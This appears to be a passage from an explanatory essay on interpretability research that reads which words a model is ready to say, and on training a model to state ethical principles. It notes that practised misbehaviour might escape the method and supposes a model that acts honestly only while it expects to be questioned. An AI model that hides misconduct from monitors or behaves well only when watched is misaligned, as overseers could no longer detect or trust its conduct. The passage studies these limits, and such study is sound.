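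Gurnee and colleagues' method covers only concepts that fit a single entry in the model's vocabulary, often one short word, and it captures the reportable part of the network's activity only approximately. They add that some calculations never pass through this part, and that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not either. For example, a model could habitually call every bridge without rust "sound" without any word for deception appearing in the method's results.

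In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change what guides the model. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the words it is ready to say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it thinks in that situation. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, although they had never trained the better behaviour directly. "Ethical", "honest" and "integrity" were now among the words it was ready to say, and when they removed the patterns for those words, most of the improvement disappeared.

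This comes closer to changing an aim than anything else here. A model that had only learned new answers would have no reason to act differently when nobody asks for them, and removing the patterns showed that the model was using them. But the training worked by preparing the model for a question about its conduct. The model may weigh honesty because it has come to care about it, or because it has learned to act as though someone might ask. In the second case, it might stop weighing honesty when it is confident that nobody ever will.
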